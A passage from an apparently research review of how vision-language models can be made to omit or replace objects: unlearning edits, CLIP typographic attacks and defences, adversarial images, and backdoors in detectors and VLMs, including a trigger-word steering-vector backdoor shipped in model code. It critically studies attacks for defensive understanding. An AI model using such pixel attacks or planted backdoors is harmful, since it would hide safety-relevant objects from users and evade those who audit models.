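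Image classifiers can retain much of the information about a class even when they almost never identify it correctly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested unlearning methods on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. Four of the methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.02% or less, but linear probes still recovered the class with 70.2% to 83.4% accuracy. Probe accuracy was 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on one retrained without the class, so a network can represent a class fairly well without having learned it. If a probe finds some trace of fish after SAUCE is applied, that is therefore weak evidence that unlearning failed, unless the trace is stronger than in a model that never learned about fish.

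In practice, recovery may not require a probe. Anyone who controls the machine can remove the autoencoder to restore the original model, or apply the autoencoder only to chosen images, which would work much like a hidden trigger.

The same autoencoder can be used on other models that share the image encoder. With it, LLaVA-1.5-13B left the concept out of 84.3% of its descriptions, almost as many as the smaller model did. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which takes in images at a higher resolution, left it out of only 59.0% and kept only about half of the other concepts.

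### How Dyslexify stops CLIP from reading

CLIP learned to read text in images while training on captioned pictures. This makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone adds misleading text to a scene. If someone puts a note with the word "goose" on a cat, CLIP may classify the cat as a goose. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies these attacks on household robots, reports that such text lowered accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark.

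Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about text that appears in images. CLIP's image encoder has tokens for image patches and a summary token that collects information from them. The summary token's final state represents the whole image when CLIP compares it with a caption.

The researchers wrote incorrect class names on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained linear probes on the summary token at every layer. By the last layer, the probes identified the written class with more than 99% accuracy in all five sizes of CLIP. Information about the real object built up gradually, but information about the text appeared suddenly in the second half of the network.

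To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, how much of the summary token's attention to the patches fell on the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched heads off one at a time by setting each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text. The search stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. The share of heads switched off ranged from 4.5% in the largest model to 10.1% (29 of 288) in ViT-L.

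The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model sees a picture of a word and picks the word from a short list.

| CLIP model | ImageNet-100 with misleading text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
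| ViT-G | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The largest gain on misleading text was 22.06 points, for ViT-G, and no model lost as much as one point on ordinary ImageNet-100. But ImageNet-100 measures object recognition, so a model's inability to read would hardly affect its score. On the word test, reading accuracy dropped by 12 to 31 points with the short list and by 9 to 20 points with a longer one. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the edited models are unsuitable wherever reading is useful.

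ViT-H gained slightly more protection against misleading text than ViT-B did, but lost less than half as much reading accuracy. A better choice of heads might therefore preserve more reading ability in the smaller models.

Dyslexify stops the selected heads from writing into the summary token, but they still write into the image tokens as before. The image encoder as a whole therefore still contains information about written text, so at that level the edit causes a loss of report. The summary token seems to lose part of the information, though text can still be read from it well above chance. Hufe and colleagues trained their probes on the unedited models, so we don't know how much a probe trained on the edited ones could recover from that token.

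Dyslexify provides limited evidence about vision-language models. LLaVA's language model receives the image tokens, where the text remains available. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may therefore be less effective in such models.

### A successor that needs no labels

Dyslexify requires labelled photographs to decide which heads to switch off. In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues showed how to find the reading heads without labelled photographs in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained a network similar to a sparse autoencoder, but with a separate set of features for each attention head.

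One of their two methods measures how similar the images that activate a feature look. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that resemble each other, while a feature for lettering responds to book covers, watermarks and product labels that otherwise have little in common. A head whose features respond to dissimilar pictures is therefore probably a reading head. The other method adds text to unlabelled photographs and measures how strongly the text patches activate each head's features. The researchers then make the summary token in the selected heads attend only to itself.

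On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading text, average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 55.1% to 69.9% with the similarity method and to 70.8% with added text. Dyslexify reached 66.1% in the same comparison. The largest gain on any test was 46.9 points, but that test had fewer than 200 photographs. The similarity method lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 by one point on average and by 3.3 points in the worst case.

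A gated version switches a head off only when the head's output is much stronger than it usually is for pictures without text. This reduced the worst case to 0.4 points and kept most of the gains.

Liu and colleagues also switched off random sets of late heads, 20 for each model. Average accuracy on misleading text changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, and ordinary accuracy dropped by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The benefit therefore depends on which heads are off, and general disturbance of the network can't explain it.

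They did not measure how much the model's reading of genuine text suffers, although they expect it to. Their other results support that expectation. In ViT-B, using scrambled letters identified nearly the same heads as using real words, which suggests that the heads respond to the appearance of writing regardless of its meaning. The gate wouldn't solve this problem because, although it spares pictures without text, a genuine label would trigger it just as a misleading one would.

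The effect nearly disappeared in complete vision-language models. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off reading heads for all image tokens in seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points. The November tests again showed no effect on InternVL3.5, and switching off randomly chosen heads worked about as well as switching off reading heads on the easy and medium questions.

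Text may reach the language model through other heads, or these models may already be better at ignoring it. Either way, the large gains on CLIP do not show that switching off a few heads could make a current vision-language model blind to text.

### When the suppressed content matters

Li and colleagues list private attributes, gore, explicit material and copyrighted elements as things a model might need to leave out. *SIEVE* (2026) gives a privacy example in which the aim is to hide one fact about a person in a picture. When asked for an architect's profession, the edited model answered "marine biologist". It still correctly answered "Japan" when asked for another person's associated country. The edit kept the architect's profession private, but the model now makes a false statement about the architect.

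Melanoma detection is a good case for suppressing text. When Hufe and colleagues added misleading words to photographs of skin lesions, a CLIP model's accuracy at detecting melanoma fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4% without reducing accuracy on the original photographs. Words beside a lesion don't change how it looks, so the model has little to gain from reading them. But X-rays often carry an "R" that marks the patient's right side. A model that can't read the marker might describe the correct finding on the wrong side, though nobody has tested this.

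The conflict is more serious when the text is a warning. Suppose a photograph shows a bottle of clear liquid with a handwritten label that says "acid". A model that ignores the label gives the right answer if the bottle contains water and the label is a prank, but a dangerous answer if it contains acid. The photographs could be identical in both cases, so no edit to the model's vision can make it right about both. None of these studies tested warning labels, but the losses on the word test suggest that Dyslexify would make CLIP miss many of them.

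One alternative is to remove the text from the picture. Hufe and colleagues used ordinary text-detection software to find words and blur them before CLIP received the image. On ImageNet-100 with misleading text, this worked better than Dyslexify for all five models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most 0.3 points. A strong blur leaves the model little of the text to recover, but the system still has the original photograph and the location of the text, so it could warn the user or have another program read the label. The drawback is that every picture needs extra processing.

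An encoder could also read text only when the task requires it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture and can represent either the object or the text. Instructing it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading words. It could still read the bottle's label if instructed to, but it would need the right instruction for each question.

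A model that suppresses an object can either refuse to describe the image or describe it fluently with something missing. Li and colleagues treat refusals as a failure because the user also gets no description of the person, the hand and the tree. But after a refusal, the user at least knows that the model is withholding something. Someone who cannot see the picture would have no way to know that the "large odd-shaped object" was a fish. A system could suppress a concept openly by describing the rest of the scene and adding that it has left one item out.

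## Altered images that hide an object from an unmodified model

ProjectAway, SAUCE and the other edits described so far change what happens inside the model. Someone who can only supply a picture can sometimes get a similar result by changing its pixels. The model is unmodified, and a person can still see the object in the picture, but the model's answer leaves it out.

### How a picture can do the work of an edit

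An image encoder computes its hidden states from pixels, and anyone with the encoder's weights can calculate how each pixel affects each state. An attacker can therefore choose target states, such as those for a street without a truck, and adjust the pixels until the encoder produces states close to them. The language model then receives much the same image tokens as it would if the attacker had edited the hidden states directly.

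Phute and Balakrishnan (2025), in *VISOR*, tested how closely an image can match the effect of a steering vector, though they steered the model's behaviour, not its perception of objects. They wanted to show that blocking access to a model's internals does not protect it from steering. They used full access to two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, to prepare images that replace the user's picture. One test measured how much probability the model gave to refusing a request rather than complying. LLaVA scored 64.3 out of 100 without steering. A steering vector raised the score to 93.4 or lowered it to 33.4, and the images raised it to 83.1 or lowered it to 41.7. On Idefics2, the images had a larger effect than the vectors.

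The two routes still differ in practice:

| | Edit inside the model | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed to prepare it | the model's hidden states or weights | usually the image encoder's weights, sometimes only those of a similar encoder |
| Access needed to use it | control of the weights, the code or the machine | the ability to supply a picture |
| Persistence | until someone removes the edit | as long as the file stays intact, since resizing or compression may undo the change |
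| Reach | every picture the model processes, or those the operator chooses | one picture, but potentially every question about it |

Altering one photograph of a dog does not hide the dog in a new photograph. However, an altered image can affect models that the attacker has never had access to. *VISOR++* (2025) prepared steering images on several models at once and reports early signs that they also influence other models, including closed ones. A backdoor involves changing both the image and the model, by placing a trigger in the image and training the model's weights to respond to it.

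### Suppressing a region or blending it in

*VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents a privacy tool for people who share photographs with friends but don't want AI systems to read certain parts. Blurring those parts would hide them from the friends too. VIP instead alters the picture so that the model's image encoder gives little attention to a chosen region and passes on little information from it. The tool needs access only to the encoder.

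The researchers tested VIP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had already recognized the object. When asked whether the object was there, LLaVA-1.5 still detected it in 1.7% of the altered photographs, BLIP-2 in 6.1% and InstructBLIP in 10.5%.

It is harder to judge how well the models described everything else. Captions of the original and altered images had a similarity score of 0.51 for LLaVA and 0.30 for the other two models, where 1 means identical in meaning. But the hidden region covered 62% to 63% of the picture on average, so even a perfect caption of the remainder would differ from the original. The scores therefore do not separate the intended loss of the object from damage to the rest of the description.

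Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, argue that suppression does cause such damage. Their alternative, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), makes the hidden states in the object's region resemble those of its surroundings, so that the language model processes a dog on a lawn as more lawn. It also tries to leave the states outside the region unchanged. They present the method as both an attack and a privacy tool, and assume the attacker has the model's full architecture and weights.

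They used the same three models, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a set of busier COCO scenes. Each model captioned every picture before and after the change, and three measures compared the captions:

- **Concealment** is the share of pictures whose original caption names the target object and whose new caption does not.
- **Preservation** is the share of objects in the original caption that the new caption still mentions.
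- **Hallucination** is the share of objects in the new caption that were not in the original one and that a separate object detector cannot find in the altered picture.

Each cell gives the result for VIP, then for BCR.

| Photographs and model | Concealment | Preservation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, InstructBLIP | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.57, 0.81 | 0.43, 0.19 |
| ImageNet, BLIP-2 | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.59, 0.83 | 0.41, 0.17 |
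| ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.48, 0.14 |
| COCO, InstructBLIP | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.42, 0.77 | 0.58, 0.23 |
| COCO, BLIP-2 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.21 |
| COCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.52, 0.18 |

BCR scores 0.89 to 0.98 on concealment and 0.77 to 0.86 on preservation. It hides objects about as well as VIP on ImageNet and somewhat better on COCO, and it preserves more of the original caption.

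The last two columns probably don't show separate advantages, because preservation and hallucination add up to exactly 1 in every row for BCR. In the full results, which cover four ways of hiding an object, the sum is 1 in 23 of the 24 combinations of method, model and set of photographs. The exception is VIP on LLaVA with ImageNet, where it is 1.10.

The definitions don't require preservation and hallucination to have such a regular sum, because preservation is a share of the old caption's objects and hallucination is a share of the new caption's. For example, if the old caption names a dog, a person, a bench, a tree and a ball, and the new one names the person, the bench, the tree and a cat that isn't there, preservation is 3/5 (0.60) and hallucination is 1/4 (0.25), which add up to 0.85. The regular sum suggests that the two columns report a single measurement, or that the calculations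 did not follow the published definitions. It is safer to count the columns as one finding, that BCR changes the rest of the caption less than VIP does.

Other figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate test on InstructBLIP, the complete method had a hallucination rate of 0.08, compared with 0.19 in the main results, although concealment and preservation were almost the same. The formula for preservation also counts the hidden object as lost content, so if the original caption named five objects, a successful concealment could score at most 0.80. For LLaVA to score 0.86 on ImageNet, its original captions would have to name at least seven objects on average.

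The comparison with VIP is also uneven, because it tested VIP under a limit known to make it perform worse. Guesmi and Shafique let both methods change each colour value by up to 0.2 of its range (51 of 255 steps), which is a large allowance. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues set no limit in their main tests of VIP. When they tried a limit of 0.2, caption similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.18 for both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

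BCR probably changed most pixels by much less than its limit allowed. Its images scored 0.94 to 0.96 for visual similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, while VIP's scored 0.65 to 0.80. This difference could affect the hallucination rates, because the detector examines the altered images and may miss real objects in VIP's more distorted ones. Those objects would then count as invented.

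All three models date from 2023. Guesmi and Shafique write that BCR also applies to models whose internals the attacker cannot see, but their experiments assume full access. They also acknowledge that repeated yes/no questions about the region may still reveal information about the hidden object. In those cases, the alteration stopped the model from reporting the object without removing all information about it.

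### Does a gap make the model invent objects?

Guesmi and Shafique think VIP causes extra hallucinations because suppressing a region produces hidden states that don't fit the rest of the picture, and the language model fills the gap with something plausible. One photograph shows a person near some pigeons and a park bench. After VIP, InstructBLIP described an abstract painting and mentioned a fire hydrant. After BCR, it still mentioned the pigeons and the bench, but not the person. Guesmi and Shafique conclude that the mismatched hidden states cause the hallucinations, not the object's absence.

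The comparison with VIP cannot establish this, because VIP also distorted the images more. Some of BCR's own results count against the conclusion. Two weaker versions of the method hid the object in 22% and 41% of cases and had hallucination rates of 0.07 and 0.11. The version that hid it in 91% of cases had a rate of 0.18. All three were designed to avoid leaving a gap, yet hallucination rose with concealment, as one would expect if an object's absence alone is enough to make the model hallucinate.

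BCR also caused at least one clear hallucination, although Guesmi and Shafique call it a substitution that suits the scene. In a picture of a coral reef, the model reported a sea urchin that wasn't there in place of the hidden object.

Other experiments show that models invent objects even when nobody has suppressed a region. Wang and colleagues masked the patches that LLaVA-1.5 attended to most when it named an absent object. This removed about two thirds of the hallucinations, whereas masking should have made hallucination worse if gaps were the main cause. The removed hallucinations had come from something ambiguous in the picture, such as a dark, blurry rectangle that the model called a cell phone. The rest persisted, and the model's attention moved to other patches, which suggests that the model was relying on context, as when it reports a microwave because the picture shows a kitchen.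 However, the masked areas were small, and the count covered only the original hallucinations, so masking may have created new ones.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that models often remain confident that an object is in a picture after it has been removed, because the surrounding scene suggests it. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found the same for essential parts of objects, which models often report as visible after someone has edited them out. A method for hiding an object therefore has to counter cues from the surrounding scene as well as the object's own pixels.

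Part of the gap hypothesis has independent support. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) showed models pictures that contradicted their usual expectations and measured how strongly the models preferred an answer based on the image. Blurring the image weakened this preference whether the expectation was strong or weak, so poor visual evidence makes a model rely more on what it expects. But blurring leaves no gap in the image, so a simpler explanation may be enough, namely that weaker evidence makes inventions more likely with or without a gap.

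Editing image tokens directly would test the gap hypothesis better than altering pixels. An experimenter could replace only an object's image tokens with zeros, an average token, or tokens copied from the background of the same picture, then count the invented objects in each set of captions. If the gap hypothesis is right, the background tokens should lead to the fewest invented objects.

### Replacing an object instead of hiding it

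Suppose a photograph shows a truck on a street. If the model describes a street with houses, it has omitted the truck. If it describes a bus on the street, it has replaced the truck.

*ADVEDM* (2025) tested omission directly, to show that altered pictures can mislead cars and robots controlled by vision-language models. The attacker has access to the image and text encoders but not the language model. Across five models, the altered pictures removed a chosen object from 76.8% of descriptions, which kept 66.7% of the other content. Each colour value changed by at most 8 of 255 steps, less than a sixth of what BCR allowed, so hiding an object doesn't require a large change.

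The hidden objects in two sets of 100 road scenes included vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The models made the wrong decision the attacker wanted in 74.5% and 80.8% of cases. Older attacks that disturb the whole image succeeded less than 20% of the time. They often left the scene in conflict with the model's instructions, and the model returned an error instead of a driving decision.

In *V-Attack* (2025), which appeared at a 2026 conference, Nie, Zhang and colleagues altered images to try to make models report one object as another, such as a banana as an apple. They had no access to the models they attacked, so they prepared the images on public versions of CLIP and relied on the effect carrying over. A full replacement scored 1 and a partial change 0.5. On 300 COCO images, the average score for captions was 0.668 for GPT-4o, 0.534 for GPT-5, 0.441 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro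 and 0.263 for Anthropic's Claude 4.

An average score of 0.534 could mean that anywhere from 7% to 53% of the captions contained a full replacement, depending on how many changes were partial. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their successors may respond differently.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered photographs so that Qwen3-VL would describe a different main subject and a largely different scene. They had full access to the model and changed each colour value by at most 4 of 255 steps. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. This happened for 38.2% of 469 pairs of pictures, although the model confirmed the new object for 80.6%. Some answers blended the two pictures. For example, when they altered a photograph of a dog so that the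 model would report a cat, it described the cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog photograph.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with other methods shows that a method can succeed at hiding one object or inserting another without doing both. One method made the model deny the original object in up to 31% of cases, but the model named the intended new one in only about 0.5%. Another often inserted the new object without removing the old one. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their own alterations survive compression or work on other models, and their method did not converge on LLaVA-1.5.

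Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, also found that disrupting a description is much easier than choosing its replacement. They measured the robustness of four open models, all newer than LLaVA-1.5, against an attacker who has only the image encoder. The alterations changed the main idea of the description in 93% to nearly 100% of cases, but produced a description of a chosen, unrelated picture in only 2% to 47%. In one success, the model described a tank as an ambulance. The high disruption rates are weak evidence about concealment, because both a completely wrong description and an otherwise accurate one that omits a single object count as successes.

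### What carries over to representation edits

When an altered picture makes a model omit one object and describe the rest correctly, the picture's image tokens cause the omission without any change to the language model. Someone who can write to the hidden states could insert the same tokens directly, so for that picture a direct edit can do at least as much as the alteration did.

These attacks don't show that one projection could hide an object in every picture. They calculate a new change for each picture and can move each token in a different direction, while a linear erasure applies one rule to all of them. The attacks may also act at a different stage from the erasure. Altered pixels affect the image tokens before they enter the language model, so these results are a poor guide to late edits such as ProjectAway's at layer 19 of LLaVA.

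A failed image attack is weak evidence that a model would resist a direct edit to its hidden states. In Zini and colleagues' test, about 98% of attempts to replace the description failed on Phi-3.5-Vision. But an image attack can produce only the hidden states that result from slightly altered images, and a direct edit isn't limited to those.

Neither the VIP study nor the BCR study trained a probe on the model's hidden states for the altered pictures, so we don't know how much information about the object remained. To train a probe that detects dogs, for example, the experimenter would also need to alter the pictures without dogs in the same way, over a region of similar size. Otherwise, the probe could learn to detect the alteration instead of the dog.

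## Backdoors that suppress or replace what a model sees

Someone who plants a backdoor changes the model in advance, but the change has no effect until a trigger appears, such as a printed pattern, an ordinary object or a word in the user's question. A backdoor therefore falls between an altered picture, which hides an object only in that picture, and an edit such as SAUCE, which affects every picture the model processes.

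A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. If a model misses every bicycle, an average over all kinds of object can hide the failure, but a separate test on 100 photographs of bicycles will reveal it. If the model misses bicycles only when a certain sticker is in view, neither test will show any change unless the sticker happens to be in a photograph. If one photograph in 1,000 contains the sticker by chance, a set of 100 has about a 10% chance of including it, and one extra missed bicycle would look like an ordinary error.

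Researchers have studied attackers who slip altered examples into other people's training data, attackers who train and publish a model, and attackers who supply the code that runs a model.

### Object detectors that lose a person on cue

The clearest demonstrations involve object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find but write no sentences. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) altered part of the training data so that a detector would miss any person marked with a small chessboard pattern. The attacker has no access to the training process. Across two detectors and two photo collections, the pattern removed 55.3% to 80.0% of the people, meaning that the detector's confidence in them fell below 50%. The same pattern removed fewer than 5% of objects on detectors trained on unaltered data, so it did not work merely by covering them up.

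After Chan and colleagues further trained two of the backdoored detectors on a new collection of clean data, the pattern still hid 63.0% of people from one and 50.9% from the other. Backdoors that changed an object's label instead of hiding it mostly stopped working, with success rates below 20%. The pattern was less effective on a rarer kind of object, hiding sheep only 37.2% of the time.

In the same year, Ma, Li and colleagues used an ordinary T-shirt as the trigger in *Dangerous Cloaking*. The detector missed a person wearing the shirt in videos of real scenes.

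By 2026, researchers had made such backdoors much less dependent on where the trigger appears. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used a mug as the trigger to make a newer type of detector miss every object of a chosen category. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with the mug in a standard position and 99.4% on average with the mug moved across the whole image. An older method reached 99.6% in the standard position but only 9.7% across the image. The detector's accuracy score on ordinary pictures fell only from 72.2 to 71.7. However, the researchers digitally inserted photographs of the mug, taken from several angles, into the test images, so the T-shirt videos are better evidence about physical triggers.

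A backdoor only has to remove one bounding box to hide an object from a detector. A backdoored vision-language model must also describe the rest of the image plausibly, and it may infer the hidden object from its surroundings.

### A model that stops naming cats

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks that leave the pixels unchanged. In the first, the trigger is something naturally present in the picture, such as a dog. When the trigger was present, LLaVA-1.5 added a planted phrase to its caption in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the training data. This attack shows that ordinary content can serve as a trigger, though it does not hide any objects. An image filter that disabled older backdoors with pixel triggers did not stop it.

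The second attack makes a model stop outputting the word "cat" when an image contains one. The attacker controls both the training data and the training process. A temporary branch of the network represents the model's hidden states as 100 readable features, including "pointed ears", "soft fur" and "whisker length". Training suppresses the features that contribute most to the word "cat", and the rest of the model learns to produce output consistent with that suppression. The attacker then removes the branch, which returns the model to its original structure.

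Shen and colleagues describe "cat" as a label absent from the training data because they removed every example whose caption mentioned a cat. But they filtered only the data for the final stage. The branch had already learned which features go with which words from unfiltered data, so the attack still relied on information about cats.

They tested LLaVA-1.5 on COCO pictures that a clean model captioned with the word "cat". Their published counts imply 176 such pictures. The attack succeeded if the new caption did not contain the word. They then had GPT-5 nano sort the successes into three groups. The last column shows CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones, on each collection's full test set.

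| Training data | "Cat" missing | Something else named | Synonym used | Cat left out | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 60 (34.1%) | 55 | 0 | 5 | 104.8 → 96.6 |
| Flickr30k | 124 (70.5%) | 107 | 0 | 17 | 94.0 → 91.2 |
| COCO | 174 (98.9%) | 126 | 26 | 22 | 137.9 → 118.5 |

The headline figure of 98.9% overstates how often the model missed the cat, because 26 of the captions used a synonym such as "kitten", which shows that the model had recognized the animal. The attack mostly replaced the cat with something else, often a dog (72% of the 176 pictures), and omitted it as a by-product in 12.5%.

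The model trained on COCO also got worse at describing other things. Its CIDEr score fell by 14%. If the 176 cat pictures belong to the 5,000-picture test set, they make up 3.5% of it, so lowering every cat caption from an average score to zero would explain only about a quarter of the drop.

Some objects were affected much more than others. The share of captions that failed to mention a teddy rose from 52% to 97%, and the share for a mouse rose from 20% to 80%. The shares for a bus, a balcony and a mug hardly changed. Shen and colleagues suggest that captions omitted teddies and mice more often because people associate them with cats. Shared features such as "soft fur" are a plausible explanation for the teddy, much like the overlap between the "dog" and "wolf" directions. The explanation is less clear for the mouse. In COCO's labels, "mouse" means a computer mouse, which has little in common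 with a cat, but we don't know whether the test pictures came from COCO.

With LLaVA-1.5 trained on Flickr8k, the attack removed the word "woman" from 76.3% of captions, "giraffe" from 72.5%, "zebra" from 52.7% and "vase" from 50.0%. The altered captions sometimes described giraffes and zebras as dogs. Some replaced the vase with "a bouquet of flowers", which may correctly describe the picture. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attack removed "cat" from 55.1% of captions and "black" from 98.8%, while CIDEr fell by about 18% in both cases.

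In a side experiment similar to the direct edits of hidden states in earlier sections, Shen and colleagues set the features linked to "cat" to zero without training the model to compensate. The word disappeared from every caption, but CIDEr fell to 61.8 with five features suppressed and to 40.5 with 20, both far below the scores in the table. Training the suppression into the model kept the captions much more usable but made the attack less successful on the smaller collections.

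The finished model probably still holds information about the cat. The attack retrained only the connector, so the image encoder produces the same states as before. Shen and colleagues did not train a probe on the connector's output to measure how much of that information reaches the language model.

Although they call this attack a backdoor, its only trigger is the cat itself. With a separate trigger, such as a sticker, the model would name the cat in ordinary photographs and fail only when the trigger was also present. Because this attack applies to all cats, anyone who tests the model on a few dozen pictures of cats would notice it, and an attacker could not use it to hide one cat while the model reports the others. In both respects it resembles SAUCE more than BadDet.

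### Triggers that replace a car or the whole picture

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) does include separate triggers. It compares 12 ways of planting a backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, mostly by altering about 1% of the examples used for further training. Two of the five attack goals concern what the model sees. In "concept substitution", the trigger makes the model output "banana" instead of "car". In "perceptual hijack", the trigger makes the model respond to any picture as if it showed the Mona Lisa.

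The table gives success rates in percent. Where several methods use the same type of trigger, it gives the range.

| Trigger | Mona Lisa, LLaVA | Mona Lisa, Qwen | Car to banana, LLaVA | Car to banana, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the question | 98.1–99.7 | 97.6–99.6 | 53.1–73.0 | 18.2–77.5 |
| Small patch in the picture | 0.6 | 3.0 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| Faint image over the whole picture | 93.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 36.3 |
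| Words and picture together | 98.4–99.1 | 96.2–98.5 | 36.4–77.5 | 26.5–55.9 |

Replacing the whole picture was easier than replacing one object, probably because the Mona Lisa answer need not depend on the real picture, while the banana answer has to keep the rest of the response intact. The small patch did even worse at substitution than the table suggests, because 11.2% of LLaVA's answers and 7.9% of Qwen's replaced a car with "banana" even without the patch. With five times as many altered examples, the patch worked better on LLaVA, reaching 59.5% for the Mona Lisa and 64.8% for the banana.

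Words were more reliable triggers than a pattern, even when the researchers trained a model to respond to a combination of the two. For these two goals, the pattern alone never activated the backdoor in more than 11.2% of cases, while the words alone often did nearly as well as both together. This matters for concealment because the person who wants to hide an object may not control the question. Someone can put a sticker on a bicycle, but the user decides what to ask about the photograph. A word trigger would be more useful to a company that writes instructions its users never see.

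The damage to normal behaviour seems small. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 1.5 points in both models. Caption scores rose sharply after training, from 37.6 to about 138 for Qwen, but they are less informative. The baseline is the models before any further training, and that training also taught them to write captions in the style the benchmark rewards.

Most readers would be suspicious of a description that has a banana parked at the kerb, or of a traffic camera that reports the Mona Lisa, so neither goal amounts to quiet omission. The banana backdoor also gives little reason to think that the model has stopped seeing the car. The model learned from answers in which "banana" had replaced "car", and it could produce such answers by recognizing the car and then writing "banana", which would be a loss of report rather than perception.

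### A dormant steering vector in the program code

The attacks on vision-language models described so far require training. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, July 2026) shows that a backdoor can instead ship in the code that defines a model. The code checks the user's text for a trigger word and, if it finds the word, adds a fixed steering vector to the hidden states at one layer. Otherwise, the model behaves as usual.

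The attacker needs only a way to distribute the altered model, not access to the user's data, machine or instructions. Many legitimate models come with their own code, and users routinely allow it to run. Further training would not normally disable the trigger check, because the check contains no learned values. Reading the code is not a dependable safeguard either, since 13 of 14 reviewers missed the addition even after a warning.

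Briglia and colleagues tested three effects on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The trigger made the models refuse harmless requests in 98.7% to 100% of cases. It made them judge harmful images harmless in every case. It also made them identify cars of other brands as BMWs almost every time.

The test on harmful images can't establish that the model fails to see their content. The researchers asked whether each image was harmful and counted any answer that began with "No" as a success, so a vector that only pushes the model toward "No" would pass as easily as one that hides a weapon. Asking the triggered model to describe the image, or asking it a question whose correct answer is "No", would help to distinguish these two effects. In the BMW test, the model still reports a car and gets only the brand wrong.

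The trigger for refusals and harmful images was the word "image", which would be a poor choice for a real attacker because POPE's questions and a common captioning prompt contain it. The results show that the backdoor works when triggered, but this version would fail many ordinary tests, a problem that a rarer trigger word would avoid.

Adding the same vector to every hidden state removes no information, so even a vector that stopped the model from mentioning dogs would cause only a loss of report at that layer. Briglia and colleagues chose addition over projection because addition preserves other features.

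### Whether anyone has hidden a real object

Backdoors can make object detectors miss real objects. In vision-language models, no published experiment appears to have shown a triggered backdoor that makes the model leave out a chosen real object and describe the rest of the scene correctly. Omission is not among the five goals in *BackdoorVLM* or the goals of the ten earlier attacks listed there, which insert text, replace concepts, bypass safety rules or change driving decisions. The nearest result is the 22 captions in which Shen and colleagues' model left out a cat, but those omissions were incidental and had no separate trigger.

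One reason for the gap may be that omission is harder to measure than replacement. Saying "banana" when there is no banana is clearly an error, but a model may leave out a bench even without a backdoor, as LLaVA-1.5 does with about half of the labelled objects on AMBER. A convincing test would use photographs in which the backdoored model reports the object without the trigger, then add the trigger and measure how often the object disappears from the description and how much of the rest stays the same. It would also show the trigger to an unmodified model, as Chan and colleagues did with their detectors, to rule out that the trigger merely distracts the model or covers the object.

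There also appears to be no public record of anyone using a backdoor to hide an object from a deployed vision-language model. Briglia and colleagues cite a recent attack on LiteLLM, a software package that connects programs to language models, as evidence that attackers can compromise trusted AI software. They do not say the attack changed what any model sees.

There is no sign of such attacks, but that is only weak evidence that none exist. A user who cannot see the photograph cannot notice a missing object, and one who can see it would probably take the omission for an ordinary mistake. However, someone who wants to hide an object in one photograph can often do so by altering the picture instead of the model.

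### From a hallucination edit to usable concealment

To turn a hallucination remedy into a practical means of concealment, someone would have to combine several abilities that researchers have mostly demonstrated separately.

| Ability | What experiments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen real object from the answer | SAUCE kept objects and sports out of 86.3% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | that one edit can do this reliably without damaging the rest |
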